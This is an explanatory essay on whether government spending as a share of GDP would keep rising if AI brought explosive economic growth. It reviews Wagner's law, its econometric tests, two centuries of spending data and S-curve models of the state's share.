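# Will the state's share of spending keep rising if AI brings explosive economic growth?

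## What the spending share measures and what explosive growth would mean

The spending share, the standard measure of the size of a state, is a government's annual spending divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services the country produces that year. In the countries that are now rich, the share was around a tenth two centuries ago and is between a third and more than a half today. Some economists think that artificial intelligence could make output grow about ten times faster than it does now. An economy growing that fast could soon pay for today's schools, hospitals and pensions with a small fraction of its income, but it could also afford a great deal more of them. No published study models what would happen to the spending share under such growth, so any answer is an extrapolation.

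### What the ratio counts

The numerator covers general government, which means central, state and local government and social security funds. Both spending and GDP are at current prices. Coverage varies slightly between countries, and the International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Monitor* of April 2026 lists what each country's figures include. In the IMF tables, for example, Korea's general government balance covers the central government and social security funds but not local government. A gap of a few percentage points between two countries may therefore reflect differences in coverage.

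Government spending has four main parts. Public services are those the state funds and provides to people, such as schooling, health care and policing. Transfers are payments to people for which the state receives no good or service in return, such as pensions and unemployment benefit. Investment buys things that last, such as roads and buildings. Interest goes to the holders of government debt, and Our World in Data's *Government spending as share of GDP* (2025) includes it in the total, as most such series do. The IMF reports that interest payments rose from 2% to nearly 3% of global GDP in four years as governments refinanced old debt at higher rates. This increase raised spending as a share of GDP without funding any more public services.

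In the first quarter of 2026, governments in the European Union spent 49.8% of GDP, and those in the euro area 50.2%, according to Eurostat's *Seasonally adjusted government deficit at 3.1% of GDP in the euro area*. EU governments collected 46.6% of GDP in revenue and borrowed nearly all of the rest. In the United States, federal, state and local spending was about 35% of GDP in 2023, according to Eugene Steuerle's *How The End Of Ever-Bigger Government Still Disrupts Politics World-Wide*.

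Ireland's share is much lower, at roughly 21% of GDP in 2025. Central Statistics Office's *Government Finance Statistics 2025 (April 2026)* (2026) gives spending of €133.8 billion, and the debt figures in the same release imply a GDP of about €638 billion. Multinational companies book very large profits in Ireland, which swell GDP although much of the money belongs to shareholders abroad, so the low share doesn't mean that the Irish state is tiny.

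Government spending includes transfers such as pensions, which GDP does not count. When a pensioner spends her pension on bread, GDP counts the bread but not the pension. A spending share of 50% therefore does not mean that the state produces half of the country's output, and a state that did little except tax and redistribute the money could in principle have a share above 100%.

### What the ratio leaves out

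A government that wants to give parents 1,000 dollars per child can send a cheque or take that amount off their tax bill. The family is equally well off either way, but the cheque raises the spending share, while the tax credit reduces revenue and leaves measured spending unchanged. If the credit exceeds the tax a family owes and the state pays out the difference, national accounts may count some of the credit as spending.

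Economists call the second method a tax expenditure or tax subsidy. Steuerle's colleagues at the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, estimate US federal tax subsidies at about 6% of GDP. Data for state and local governments are sparse, so Steuerle adds a rough 2% for them and arrives at 43% of GDP for spending and tax subsidies together. Including tax subsidies closes more than half of the apparent gap with the EU, but the comparison is unfair because the EU's 49.8% excludes the tax breaks that European governments also give.

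The spending share does not count regulation. A law that makes employers pay for sick leave redistributes money much as a tax and a benefit would, but it does not appear in the budget. So a government could use tax credits or legal duties to spread much of the gains from AI, and the spending share would hardly change.

### When the share rises

Everything about the direction of the share follows from one piece of arithmetic. Write $G$ for government spending, $Y$ for GDP and $s$ for the share. Then

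$$s=\frac{G}{Y}, \qquad 1+g_s=\frac{1+g_G}{1+g_Y},$$

where each $g$ is a yearly growth rate. The share rises only when spending grows faster than GDP. Ireland shows how the two can come apart. Between 2024 and 2025 Irish government spending grew by 6.4%, which most finance ministries would regard as generous. GDP, worked out from the Central Statistics Office debt figures, grew by about 13%. The share fell by more than a point.

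For public services the arithmetic has a second layer, because spending on a service is a quantity times a price. If $Q$ is the quantity of services, $P_Q$ their price, $y$ real GDP and $P$ the general price level, then

$$\frac{P_Q\,Q}{P\,y}=\frac{P_Q}{P}\times\frac{Q}{y}.$$

Public services' share of GDP equals their relative price times their quantity, divided by real GDP. Suppose a country spends 20% of GDP on public services and its real GDP grows tenfold. If people want only twice as many teaching hours, hospital visits and police patrols, and relative prices stay the same, the share falls to 4%. If the relative price of those services rises fivefold, the share stays at 20%, even though people receive the same services as in the first case. Transfers are paid in money, so their share depends instead on how many people receive them and how large the average payment is compared with GDP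 per person.

The income elasticity of spending is the percentage change in spending on something when income rises by one percent. Spending's share of income stays constant if the elasticity is one and rises if it is above one. Wagner's law, the old claim that government spending grows faster than income as countries get richer, is therefore the claim that the elasticity for government spending as a whole is above one. If the elasticity $e$ stays constant as income grows, a tenfold rise in income multiplies the share by $10^{\,e-1}$. Applying this formula to the current American and European figures gives the following:

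| Income elasticity of government spending | Share multiplied by | United States, from 35% | EU, from 49.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 11% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 28% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 35% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 1.26 | 44% | 63% |
| 1.2 | 1.58 | 55% | 79% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they show how sensitive the answer is to the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.9 is hard to distinguish from one of 1.1 in a few decades of ordinary data, but after a tenfold rise in income the EU would spend 40% of GDP at the lower value and 63% at the higher. The formula also cannot hold forever. At an elasticity of 1.2, the EU's spending would reach 100% of GDP once income had risen about 33-fold, and the relationship would surely break down before then.

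### Explosive growth and the tenfold economy

Explosive growth here means output growing roughly 30% a year, around ten times faster than today. At that rate output multiplies by ten in a little under nine years ($\ln 10/\ln 1.3\approx 8.8$), compared with about 116 years at 2% a year. Some economists use the term more strictly, for growth whose rate itself keeps rising. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses this stricter definition, which an economy can meet while still growing slowly.

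The test case from here on is the tenfold economy, in which real GDP per person is ten times today's. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which multiplies it more than tenfold, so the history of US public finances over that period is evidence. But explosive growth would be unprecedented in its speed. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, calculates that ten years of 20% growth would bring about 90 years of ordinary progress, and he doubts that economists' models can extrapolate so far outside experience. A slow tenfold rise and a fast one may also differ in which prices fall and who receives the income, both of which affect the state's share.

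### Whether such growth is likely

Trammell and Korinek (2023) give the clearest theoretical case for explosive growth in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in September 2025 and published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. They start from the premise that production currently needs both machines and workers. A factory that keeps adding machines without adding people soon gains little, so growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. In rich countries, such technology has delivered growth of about 2% a year. If machines could do the workers' tasks as well, this limit would disappear, because machines would build more machines.

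In the simplest version, the stock of machines grows at the rate $sA-d$, where $A$ is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, $s$ is the fraction of output that people reinvest and $d$ is the rate at which machines wear out. With the illustrative values $A=1$, $s=0.4$ and $d=0.1$, the stock grows by 30% a year, and output eventually grows at nearly the same rate.

Trammell and Korinek argue that limited land and minerals need not prevent much faster growth. They note that natural resources account for less than 5% of income today. In a model where resources keep a 5% share, full automation still raises long-run growth more than tenfold. By their formula, technical progress that now yields 2% growth would yield about 27%. In the same model, the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls towards zero.

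They attach no probability to any of this. They also concede that the data show no sign of it yet, since machines and workers still complement each other and the growth rate is not rising. They argue that a takeoff driven by automated research would give little warning in the statistics anyway. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test before a takeoff happens.

The historical record gives reason to doubt that AI will bring explosive growth, as Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet arrived within the last 150 years, yet American growth stayed at about 2% throughout. Jones explains this with "weak links". Production needs many tasks that cannot substitute for one another, so the scarcest of them limits total output. In one of his illustrative calculations, reported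 in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI takes over all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%.

Jones still calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up, and his slides for a talk in May 2026 sum up his view as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) presents the model behind this view, with preliminary results for two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, with most of the explosion coming at the end, when the last weak links stop holding back growth.

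In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out three paths to 2030. AI adds 1.6% to the level of GDP by that year in the modest path, 8.3% in the substantial one, and 32% in the extreme one, where growth reaches 15% a year. They attach no probabilities to these paths either. Even the extreme growth rate is only half of 30%, and an economy growing at that rate would take between 16 and 17 years to grow tenfold. The model stops at 2030 and leaves out advances in robotics, so it is of little use for judging what might come afterwards.

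*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks growth could reach 30% a year by the end of this decade. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson of 45% a year if AI could do every human task, but then sets that case aside. So 30% is near the top of a very wide range. More news about AI's abilities may not narrow that range much, because *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast it is coming.

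Governments still have to guess how fast the economy will grow. A treasury that borrows in expectation of an AI boom risks a debt crisis if the boom never comes, as Shenk (2026) points out in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. If it plans for ordinary growth and growth turns out to be explosive, it may face mass unemployment with a benefit system designed for fewer job losses.

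### More money, a larger share, or different work

People who ask whether AI will make the state bigger tend to run together three separate things.

One question is whether the state spends more in real terms. In the tenfold economy it almost certainly would. If the American government kept its share at 35%, it would have ten times as much to spend per person after general inflation, and if that share halved, it would still have five times as much. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Real income per person in the United States has more than doubled since 1980, and Steuerle notes that real federal spending per person has too, despite fights in Congress over the size of government.

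State spending can grow every year while its share of income shrinks, as in Ireland. The share can also rise without citizens getting more for it, if public services become more expensive relative to everything else.

What the government spends money on can change a great deal even if its share of GDP stays the same. According to Steuerle, a shrinking defence budget paid for much of the growth in American domestic programmes after the Second World War, without a comparable rise in taxes. Interest and programmes that continue without a new vote made up 26% of federal outlays in 1962 and 72% in 2023. In the tenfold economy, the shift could go much further. A government could keep spending at 35% of GDP, use 5% of GDP to run better schools and clinics than today's, if their relative prices did not rise much, and pay out the other 30% in cash.

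## Wagner's law and how it has been tested

Adolph Wagner (1835–1917), a German economist, made the best-known argument that richer countries end up with bigger states. He noticed that government spending was rising in Prussia, Bavaria, Switzerland, Britain and North America as they industrialised. If his law holds and continues to hold, the tenfold economy will have a larger spending share than today's. Economists have tested the law many times without settling whether it is true. *Wagner in Ireland* (Moore, 2016) cites a count of 107 papers, in which about half of the results for developed countries support the law.

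### What Wagner claimed

Wagner worked on his "law of increasing state activity" for more than fifty years, according to *Wagner's Law*, a translation of the last version, from 1911. Most of his contemporaries expected moral and economic progress to make government less necessary (Durevall and Henrekson 2010, *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*).

His first reason was that an industrial society is more complex than a farming one. It has large cities, long supply chains and many contracts between strangers, so it needs more courts, police and inspectors. Wagner also thought that once people had covered their essential needs, they would want more education, culture and welfare, and that collective bodies usually supply these more efficiently than private ones. Scholars disagree about whether he meant his law to cover transfers. Durevall and Henrekson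 think he did, because the 1911 text mentions support of the poor.

The remaining reason concerned industries such as railways, which needed more capital than private companies could raise or which tended towards monopoly. Wagner wanted the state to own and run them, and he expected them to make a profit. Modern tests mostly ignore this part of the law, and Peacock and Scott (2000), in *The Curious Attraction of Wagner's Law*, argue that the tests are misspecified as a result. National accounts place state-owned companies that sell at market prices outside general government, so a profitable state railway barely affects the spending share. A state that followed Wagner's advice by buying up data centres and selling computing capacity at market prices would likewise see little change in its spending share.

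Peacock and Scott add that Wagner was describing countries in the middle of industrialising and insisted he was not making a prediction. Cevik and Dominguez (2026), in *Wagner in the Balkans?*, likewise treat the law as a pattern that accompanies the move from farming to industry and need not hold at every level of income. Extending it to an economy transformed by AI goes beyond what Wagner claimed.

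### Spending more and spending a larger share

Wagner didn't state his law as an equation, so later economists wrote several versions. Some are used to test whether total government spending rises with income, others whether spending per person does, and others whether spending as a share of GDP does. Only the last directly tests whether the state grows relative to the economy.

Wagner's law can be read as a claim about total government spending or about spending as a share of GDP. Ireland's experience in 2025 fits only the first reading, because spending rose while its share of GDP fell. For the share to rise, spending must grow faster than income, which means an income elasticity above one. Durevall and Henrekson quote Wagner's 1883 statement that spending may rise both absolutely and "as a percentage of national income", and take this as good evidence that he had the share in mind.

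The different equations make the literature easy to misread. Many papers estimate

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{G}{Y}\right)=\alpha+\beta\ln y,$$

where $y$ is real GDP per person. Here $\beta$ is the elasticity of the share, which equals the elasticity of spending minus one, and any value above zero supports Wagner. A coefficient of 0.7 is therefore strong support in a paper of this kind and a refutation in a paper that has spending itself on the left-hand side. All the estimates below are elasticities of spending, with one added to the published figure where necessary.

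One popular version compares total spending with income per person, so population growth inflates the elasticity it measures. If the population grows by 1% a year, income per person grows by 2% and the state's share of the economy stays constant, total spending grows by about 3%. The apparent elasticity is then 1.5, although the state's share has not risen.

### The argument and its weak points

Set out as premises, the modern case for a rising share runs like this:

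The first premise is that public services are luxuries in the economist's sense, meaning that people want to spend a larger share of their income on them as they get richer.

Premise 2: Voters get what they demand.

Premise 3: Taxes can pay for it.

Conclusion: The spending share rises with income.

The first premise may not hold for every part of a government's budget. Education and culture may well be luxuries, but it's much less obvious that people who are twice as rich want more than twice as much policing or tax administration. *Wagner's law and governments' functions* tested the law on separate categories of spending in a panel of countries, and the results depended on the category and on the form of the equation. Overall the law seemed "more the exception than the norm". A service can also be a luxury while a country is building it up and stop being one afterwards. Raising secondary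 school enrolment from half of all children to nearly all increases spending quickly, but a country can do that only once. Rich people who want more education may also buy it privately.

An essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, argues that people want more welfare spending as they get richer, and that decades of well-funded campaigning by American libertarians have failed to change their minds. But if voters' wishes explain Wagner's law, spending should respond more strongly to income in democracies than elsewhere. *Estimating Income Elasticity of Government Expenditures*, which uses swings in the oil price to measure the response, found no support for this.

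Voters in equally rich countries also choose very different spending shares. Durevall and Henrekson note that the share in Scandinavia was about 20 percentage points higher than in the United States and Japan in the early 2000s, at similar incomes. Wagner's claim was about one country over time, so this gap is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. Swedes and Americans could start from very different shares and both want more government as they got richer. But the gap does mean that nobody can predict from income alone what share voters will settle on.

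Wagner himself saw the objection to the third premise. In the passage that Moore quotes, he conceded that a shortage of money may hold the state back for a time, but he thought that a progressive people's desire for development "will always overcome these financial difficulties". The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman were less sure, arguing in 1961 that people tolerate only a fairly fixed level of tax in peacetime, and that only a war or a similar upheaval shifts it. Durevall and Henrekson find such a shift in Sweden and Britain around the First World War. However, much of the later growth of both states came in peacetime, so the limit seems to have been more flexible than Peacock and Wiseman supposed. There must still be a limit, and its level matters a great deal if income rises tenfold.

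### What the long-run tests found

Government spending and GDP have both risen for most of the past century, and any two rising series will look related even if they aren't. Economists therefore test for cointegration, which checks whether the gap between the two series keeps returning to a stable level. The estimated long-run elasticity is meaningful if it does, but otherwise may reflect only that both series were rising.

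Lamartina and Zaghini (2008), in *Increasing Public Expenditures*, ran this kind of test on 23 rich countries from 1970 to 2006. Their method assumes that all the countries share one long-run elasticity but lets each adjust to it at its own speed. They estimate an elasticity of 1.028, with a standard error of 0.009, and conclude that the strict version of Wagner's law holds. This estimate comes from the flawed version of the equation, which sets total spending against income per person. When they use total GDP instead, the elasticity is 1.017, still slightly above one.

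Statistical significance is a poor guide to importance here. An elasticity of 1.028 would raise a 40% share to about 43% after a tenfold rise in income. Two other estimators in the same paper give elasticities of 1.13 and 1.14, which would raise the share to 54% and 55%, so the choice of method matters more than the standard error.

These figures probably also understate how strongly spending responds to real income, because the main estimates use money values, and inflation pushes up spending and GDP together. Suppose prices rise by 6% a year, real income rises by 2%, and the true elasticity is 1.2. Spending then grows by 8.4% a year and money income by 8%, so the measured elasticity is only 1.05. Using real values, Lamartina and Zaghini get 1.09, with a wider standard error of 0.046, which gives a 95% range of 1.00 to 1.18. Across that range, a tenfold rise in income would leave the share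 between 40% and 61% if relative prices didn't change.

Their country estimates vary far more, from 0.74 in Belgium to 1.54 in Ireland. Countries that were catching up, such as Greece and Spain, mostly had high estimates, which fits Wagner's claim that the state expands during industrialisation. But Moore tested Ireland from 1970 to 2012, using the same form of the equation, and found that spending had not outpaced income per person. Another method and a few more years of data reversed the result for the strongest case in the panel, so it's hard to rely much on any single country's estimate.

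The elasticity has also fallen over time. Lamartina and Zaghini first estimated it on data up to 1989, then added one year at a time, and it fell from 1.30 to 1.03 by 2006. Gallegati and Tamberi (2022) find a similar decline in *Long swings in the growth of government expenditure*, which covers 17 developed countries from 1880 to 2018. Their average elasticity is 1.97 before the Second World War, 1.77 for 1950–2018, and 1.22 for 1975–2018. In that last period, six countries, including Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, have an elasticity below one, while Spain's is 2.29.

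Even the lower average of 1.22 may be unreliable, because only Germany and Switzerland pass the cointegration test for 1975–2018. In the other 15 countries, the data show little sign of a stable long-run relationship. Gallegati and Tamberi conclude that no single theory explains the whole record, and suggest that a change in beliefs about what governments do well helped weaken the link after the 1970s.

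Durevall and Henrekson went back further, to 1800 for Sweden and 1830 for Britain. Before the 1860s the elasticity was negative in both countries, meaning real government spending per person fell as people got richer. In Britain it was 1.86 between 1864 and 1913. The law also fits both countries from 1920 to the early 1970s, but after that the elasticity is 0.96 in Sweden and 0.93 in Britain, and the cointegration tests fail. Wagner's law therefore seems to describe his own time and the half-century after the First World War fairly well, and other periods badly. *Empirical Evidence for “Wagner’s Law of Increasing Government Activity” for Austria* (Neck and Jaenicke, 2018) finds no evidence for the law in Austria, either under the Habsburg monarchy before the First World War or in the republic after the Second.

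The law might still hold for recent decades once demography is taken into account. States now spend heavily on children and pensioners, and in Sweden and Britain the number of people in these groups relative to people of working age fell for much of the period after the mid-1980s. When Durevall and Henrekson allow for this ratio, they find a stable relationship for 1920–2006, with elasticities of 1.73 in Sweden and 1.56 in Britain. Rising income may therefore have pushed the share up while demography held it down. If the tenfold economy arrived within nine years, the age structure would have little time to change, so an estimate that holds it constant seems more relevant. But even with the British elasticity, a tenfold rise in income would take the share from 40% to 145%, so the relationship can't continue unchanged through explosive growth.

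Counting the studies doesn't settle whether Wagner's law holds either. Durevall and Henrekson reviewed more than forty studies published since the early 1990s. About 35% supported the law without qualification, another 35% found no support, and the rest supported it only after adding other variables or looking at particular kinds of spending. Part of the disagreement comes from how studies treat prices. Moore finds that tests in current prices tend to support the law and tests in constant prices tend not to, as one would expect if public services become more expensive relative to other goods over time.

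### Growth that comes from outside

None of these long-run estimates fully accounts for how spending and income affect each other. A government that builds roads may raise GDP, while a recession lowers GDP and raises the bill for unemployment benefit. To isolate the effect of income on spending, economists look for an instrument, something that changes a country's income but doesn't affect its budget in any other way.

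Cevik and Dominguez use the growth of a country's trading partners, weighted by how much the country trades with each, to isolate the part of its own growth that came from abroad. For example, when Germany booms, Czech factories sell more to Germany, and Czech income rises for reasons unrelated to the Czech budget. They then look at how government spending changes when the part of growth that came from abroad is higher.

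Cevik and Dominguez study Europe from 1990 to 2024, with special attention to the Balkans. They find no evidence that rising income systematically expands government spending. Faster growth is associated with modest declines in spending, mainly in current spending, which covers day-to-day costs such as wages and benefits, while investment hardly changes. The declines are larger in countries with high debt. They conclude that Wagner's law no longer describes how modern European governments spend.

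The design alone can't support so strong a conclusion. Partner growth varies from year to year, whereas Wagner was writing about decades. A parliament sets most of its budget before it knows how fast the economy will grow, so a surprise boom will lower spending relative to GDP even if voters want a larger state and eventually get one. Booms also cut unemployment, which reduces spending on benefits without any policy change. That would lower current spending but not investment, which is the pattern they report.

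Shared shocks may also undermine the instrument. In 2009 and 2020, most of Europe slumped at once, and governments spent heavily to protect jobs and firms. Unless the estimates fully control for such shocks, weak partner growth will coincide with high spending for reasons other than income.

Lamartina and Zaghini estimate that the average rich country closes about 22% of the gap between its actual spending and its long-run level each year, and that full adjustment takes four to five years. So spending can fall in the year of a boom and still rise over the following decade.

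But a lag of five years can't explain why the share in Sweden and Britain failed to rise with income for three decades after the early 1970s. It also doesn't fit easily with the oil-price evidence. In *Estimating the permanent income elasticity of government expenditures*, Brückner, Chong and Gradstein use changes in the world oil price, weighted by each country's net oil exports, as an instrument for lasting changes in its income. The short-run elasticity is between 0.3 and 0.6, as expected if budgets lag. In the earlier version of the paper, the long-run elasticity is larger but still below one. Oil income is unusual because it is volatile and often goes straight to the state, and a cautious government may save much of it. Still, the estimates from this second instrument don't support the law in either the short run or the long run.

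Cevik and Dominguez appear to have refuted the idea that growth automatically raises public spending within a few years. They have not shown what European voters would choose over fifty years of rising income. Wagner's own version is almost impossible to refute because he allowed for delays of any length.

Under explosive growth, the lag would matter even if Wagner were right about the long run. Suppose voters always want the state to spend 40% of GDP, and it starts out doing so. GDP then grows by 30% a year, and each year the government closes 22% of the proportional gap between what it spends and what voters want. Spending falls further behind every year, and by the time the economy has grown tenfold, the share is down to roughly 15%. If growth then returned to normal, the share would recover most of the lost ground within a decade. This example extrapolates from countries that were growing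 by a few percent a year, and a finance minister whose revenue was rising so quickly would surely revise the budget faster. But it suggests that a fall in the share during an AI boom would be weak evidence of the size of state that people wanted.

### The law in the tenfold economy

Leave the lag aside and suppose that spending has fully adjusted. Multiplying the share by $10^{\,e-1}$, as before, takes a country from 40% to about 32% if the elasticity is 0.9, to 50% if it is 1.1, to 63% if it is 1.2, and to 126% if it is 1.5. Feeding published estimates into the same formula produces an even wider spread:

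| Estimate | Elasticity of spending | Share after a tenfold rise, from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Durevall and Henrekson, Britain 1973–2006 | 0.93 | 34% |
| Durevall and Henrekson, Sweden 1974–2006 | 0.96 | 36% |
| Lamartina and Zaghini, 23 countries 1970–2006, real values | 1.09 | 49% |
| Gallegati and Tamberi, 17 countries 1975–2018 | 1.22 | 66% |
| Lamartina and Zaghini, 23 countries 1970–1989, money values | 1.30 | 80% |
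| Gallegati and Tamberi, 17 countries 1950–2018 | 1.77 | 236% |

None of these economists proposed using their estimates this way. At 2% growth, real income roughly doubles in 36 years, which is the span of Lamartina and Zaghini's data. A tenfold rise is more than three doublings. With an elasticity of 1.2, one doubling raises a 40% share to 46%, a change that looks small enough to come from ordinary politics, while a tenfold rise in income raises it to 63%.

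A share of 126% is impossible for a state that provides services, because it would have to use more than the country produces. A state that mainly paid transfers could reach that share in theory, but no electorate has a reason to want its income taxed and returned several times over.

The formula becomes implausible well before the share reaches 100%. If government spending grows faster than GDP, the income that never passes through the budget has to grow more slowly. When the share is 40% and the elasticity is 1.2, a 1% rise in GDP lets that remaining income grow by 0.87%. At a share of 63% it can grow by only 0.65%. Above 83% it would have to shrink whenever the economy grew, so voters would have less private income as the country got richer. They would presumably stop asking for a larger share long before then.

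A ceiling on the state's share of GDP limits how long a high elasticity can last. If no country is willing to let government spending exceed 60% of GDP, a state that starts at 40% can't have an average elasticity above 1.18 over a tenfold rise in GDP. Even with a ceiling of 100%, the limit would be 1.40.

A formula that keeps the state's share below 100% gives lower results. Suppose the ratio of government spending to the rest of GDP, $s/(1-s)$, grows at a constant rate with income. This ratio can rise forever without $s$ reaching 100%. Starting from 40%, and with the same initial response to income, an elasticity of 1.1 still leads to about 50%. An elasticity of 1.2 leads to 59%, compared with 63% under the simple formula, and one of 1.5 leads to 82%, compared with 126%. The two formulas therefore give similar results for elasticities close to one but very different results for higher ones,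 and data from a single doubling of income aren't enough to determine which formula is right.

So an elasticity well above one cannot stay constant over a tenfold rise in income. It has to fall, as Gallegati and Tamberi's averages did between the years before the Second World War and the years after 1975.

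## Two centuries of spending shares and what explains them

The state's share of GDP was low before 1914, climbed steeply for most of the next seventy years and has risen much more slowly since about 1980. An income elasticity of spending that started well above one and then fell would produce roughly that path. But rising income is only one possible cause of the climb. Wars, the spread of the vote, ageing and better tax collection came in the same decades, and each gives a different reason to expect the share to rise or stay level in an AI boom.

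### From a tenth of GDP to nearly half

Tanzi and Schuknecht (1996), in *Reforming Government in Industrial Countries*, put average government spending in 17 industrial countries at 8.3% of GDP in 1870 and 47.2% in 1994. Higgs, in *Government Growth*, gives Tanzi and Schuknecht's later figures for six of these countries. Five are G7 members (France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The sixth, Sweden, is a useful comparison because it stayed out of both world wars.

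| Spending, % of GDP | France | Germany | Japan | United Kingdom | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c. 1870 | 12.6 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | n/a |
| 1913 | 17.0 | 14.8 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| 1920 | 27.6 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 26.2 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
| 1937 | 29.0 | 34.1 | 25.4 | 30.0 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| 1960 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 17.5 | 32.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 |
| 1980 | 46.1 | 47.9 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 | 60.1 |
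| 1996 | 55.0 | 49.1 | 35.9 | 43.0 | 32.4 | 64.1 |

The simple average of the spending share in the five G7 countries was 12% in 1913, 21% in 1920 and 28% in 1937. It was only one point higher in 1960, at 29%, partly because heavy arms spending by Germany and Japan had raised the 1937 figure. It then rose by 11 points between 1960 and 1980, but by only three between 1980 and 1996.

The early figures are rough. Our World in Data warns that the International Monetary Fund's long-run series, which most recent studies use, covers only central government in some years. A jump between two dates can therefore come from a change in coverage.

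Tanzi and Schuknecht thought governments had grown well beyond what their aims required. Literacy, life expectancy and infant mortality in 1990 were about as good in countries whose governments spent less than 40% of GDP as in those whose governments spent more than 50%. They argued that about 30% would be enough, and expected important reductions over the next few decades. Thirty years later, EU governments still spend half of GDP. Tanzi and Schuknecht may have been right that the extra spending achieved little, but they also noted that the people who receive it will fight to keep it, and the record since then supports this.

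### What the extra money paid for

Most of the increase went on social programmes. In 1910 no G7 government spent more than 1.4% of GDP on pensions, health care, poor relief and similar programmes, according to Lindert's *Social spending and the welfare state*. By 2010 their spending ranged from 17.5% in Canada to 31% in France. Comparing his figures for 1910 and 2000 with the totals for 1913 and 1996 suggests that social programmes account for between half and three-quarters of the rise in the five G7 countries in the table. Education, which Lindert counts separately, added another two to five percentage points of GDP across the G7 between 1910 and 2010.

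Government spending on old-age benefits varies much more across the G7 countries than public spending on health care. In 2010, old-age benefits ranged from 4.3% of GDP in Canada to 15.4% in Italy, while public health spending was between 7.0% and 8.4% in all seven countries. Family benefits and means-tested welfare, which dominate political argument, were less than 4% of GDP in all seven.

The same difference separates Europe from America. *The Leviathan Untamed* (Bastianin, Del Bo and Florio, 2026) reports that social protection, mostly pensions and other cash benefits, took 19.2% of GDP in the EU in 2023 and 7.9% in the United States. This gap accounts for most of the difference in total spending. The paper describes the mix of spending within each country as fairly stable, which is hard to reconcile with its own American figures. Since 1970, US defence spending has fallen from over 7%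 of GDP to 3%, while public health spending has risen from under 3% to about 10%.

So the modern state grew mainly by giving people money and paying for their medical care. Transfers use very little labour or equipment. A country can pay pensions worth 15% of GDP without training any more teachers or nurses, so a shortage of public workers would do little to stop transfers from growing in the tenfold economy.

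### An S-shaped curve

Bastianin and colleagues argue that the share in each G7 country follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. They fit the curve

$$s_t=a+\frac{b}{1+c\,e^{-dt}}$$

to the years from 1880 to 2023. Here $s_t$ is the share in year $t$, $a$ is the level from which it starts, $d$ sets the speed of the rise and $c$ its timing. They call $b$ the upper bound. Strictly, the formula levels off at $a+b$, which is a few points higher for most countries. Their results without the world-war years are:

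| | Estimated upper bound $b$, % of GDP | Standard error | Level at which the formula flattens, $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36 | 0.9 | 38 |
| Japan | 39 | 1.9 | 39 |
| United Kingdom | 41 | 2.4 | 45 |
| Canada | 42 | 2.6 | 46 |
| Germany | 48 | 16 | 56 |
| Italy | 65 | 29 | 72 |
| France | 84 | 42 | 90 |
| G7 median | 46 | 5.6 | 50 |

The data appear to leave out interest on government debt, so a ceiling for total spending would be somewhat higher still.

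The estimate for France is close to useless, because its 95% range runs from about 1% to 167% of GDP. An S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate before the data flatten out, since many different ceilings fit the same rising line, and French spending has not clearly flattened. The American estimate has a small error, but only if the share follows this curve, so it deserves some suspicion too. An earlier version of the work, *A logistic growth theory of public expenditures* (Florio and Colautti, 2005), put the average ceiling for five countries at 51.3%.

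In the theory behind the curve, one force raises the state's share of spending and another limits it. The first is Wagner's law, that richer people want more of the services governments provide. The second comes from taxes, which, as the British economist Arthur Pigou pointed out, cost people more than the money they raise because they also stop some worthwhile work and trade. This extra loss grows with the square of the tax rate. If a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by half a percent, a tax share of 20% wastes about 1% of GDP and a share of 40% wastes about 4%. Each further point of GDP in tax therefore does more harm than the last, and eventually voters refuse to pay more.

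It's a sensible account of why growth slowed, but I see difficulties in the evidence. The accelerator works through demand for services, yet transfers make up much of the rise, and Bastianin and colleagues concede in an appendix that Wagner's reasoning does not really extend to transfers.

The cost of taxation is also in dispute. According to Our World in Data's summary, Lindert's book *Growing Public* concludes that the net national cost of social programmes is "virtually zero". If he is right, something other than economic damage stopped the share from rising after 1980. Voters may simply dislike high taxes, which would also make the share level off but would give no reason to expect the same ceiling in every country.

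### The same curve in a fast-growing economy

The fitted curve depends on the calendar and not on income. For 2040 it gives the same share whether people are as rich as today or ten times richer, so it cannot be used as a forecast for explosive growth. The theory behind it does include growth. In its simplest form,

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=g_Y(e-1)\,s-k\,s^2,$$

where $g_Y$ is the growth rate of GDP, $e$ is the income elasticity of spending and $k$ is the strength of the tax brake. The share stops rising when the two terms are equal, at

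$$s^{*}=\frac{g_Y(e-1)}{k}.$$

The ceiling is therefore proportional to the growth rate. If it is 46% of GDP when the economy grows by 2% a year, it would be about 23% at 1% growth. With no growth, the state's share would eventually fall to zero. At 30% growth, the ceiling would be above 600% of GDP.

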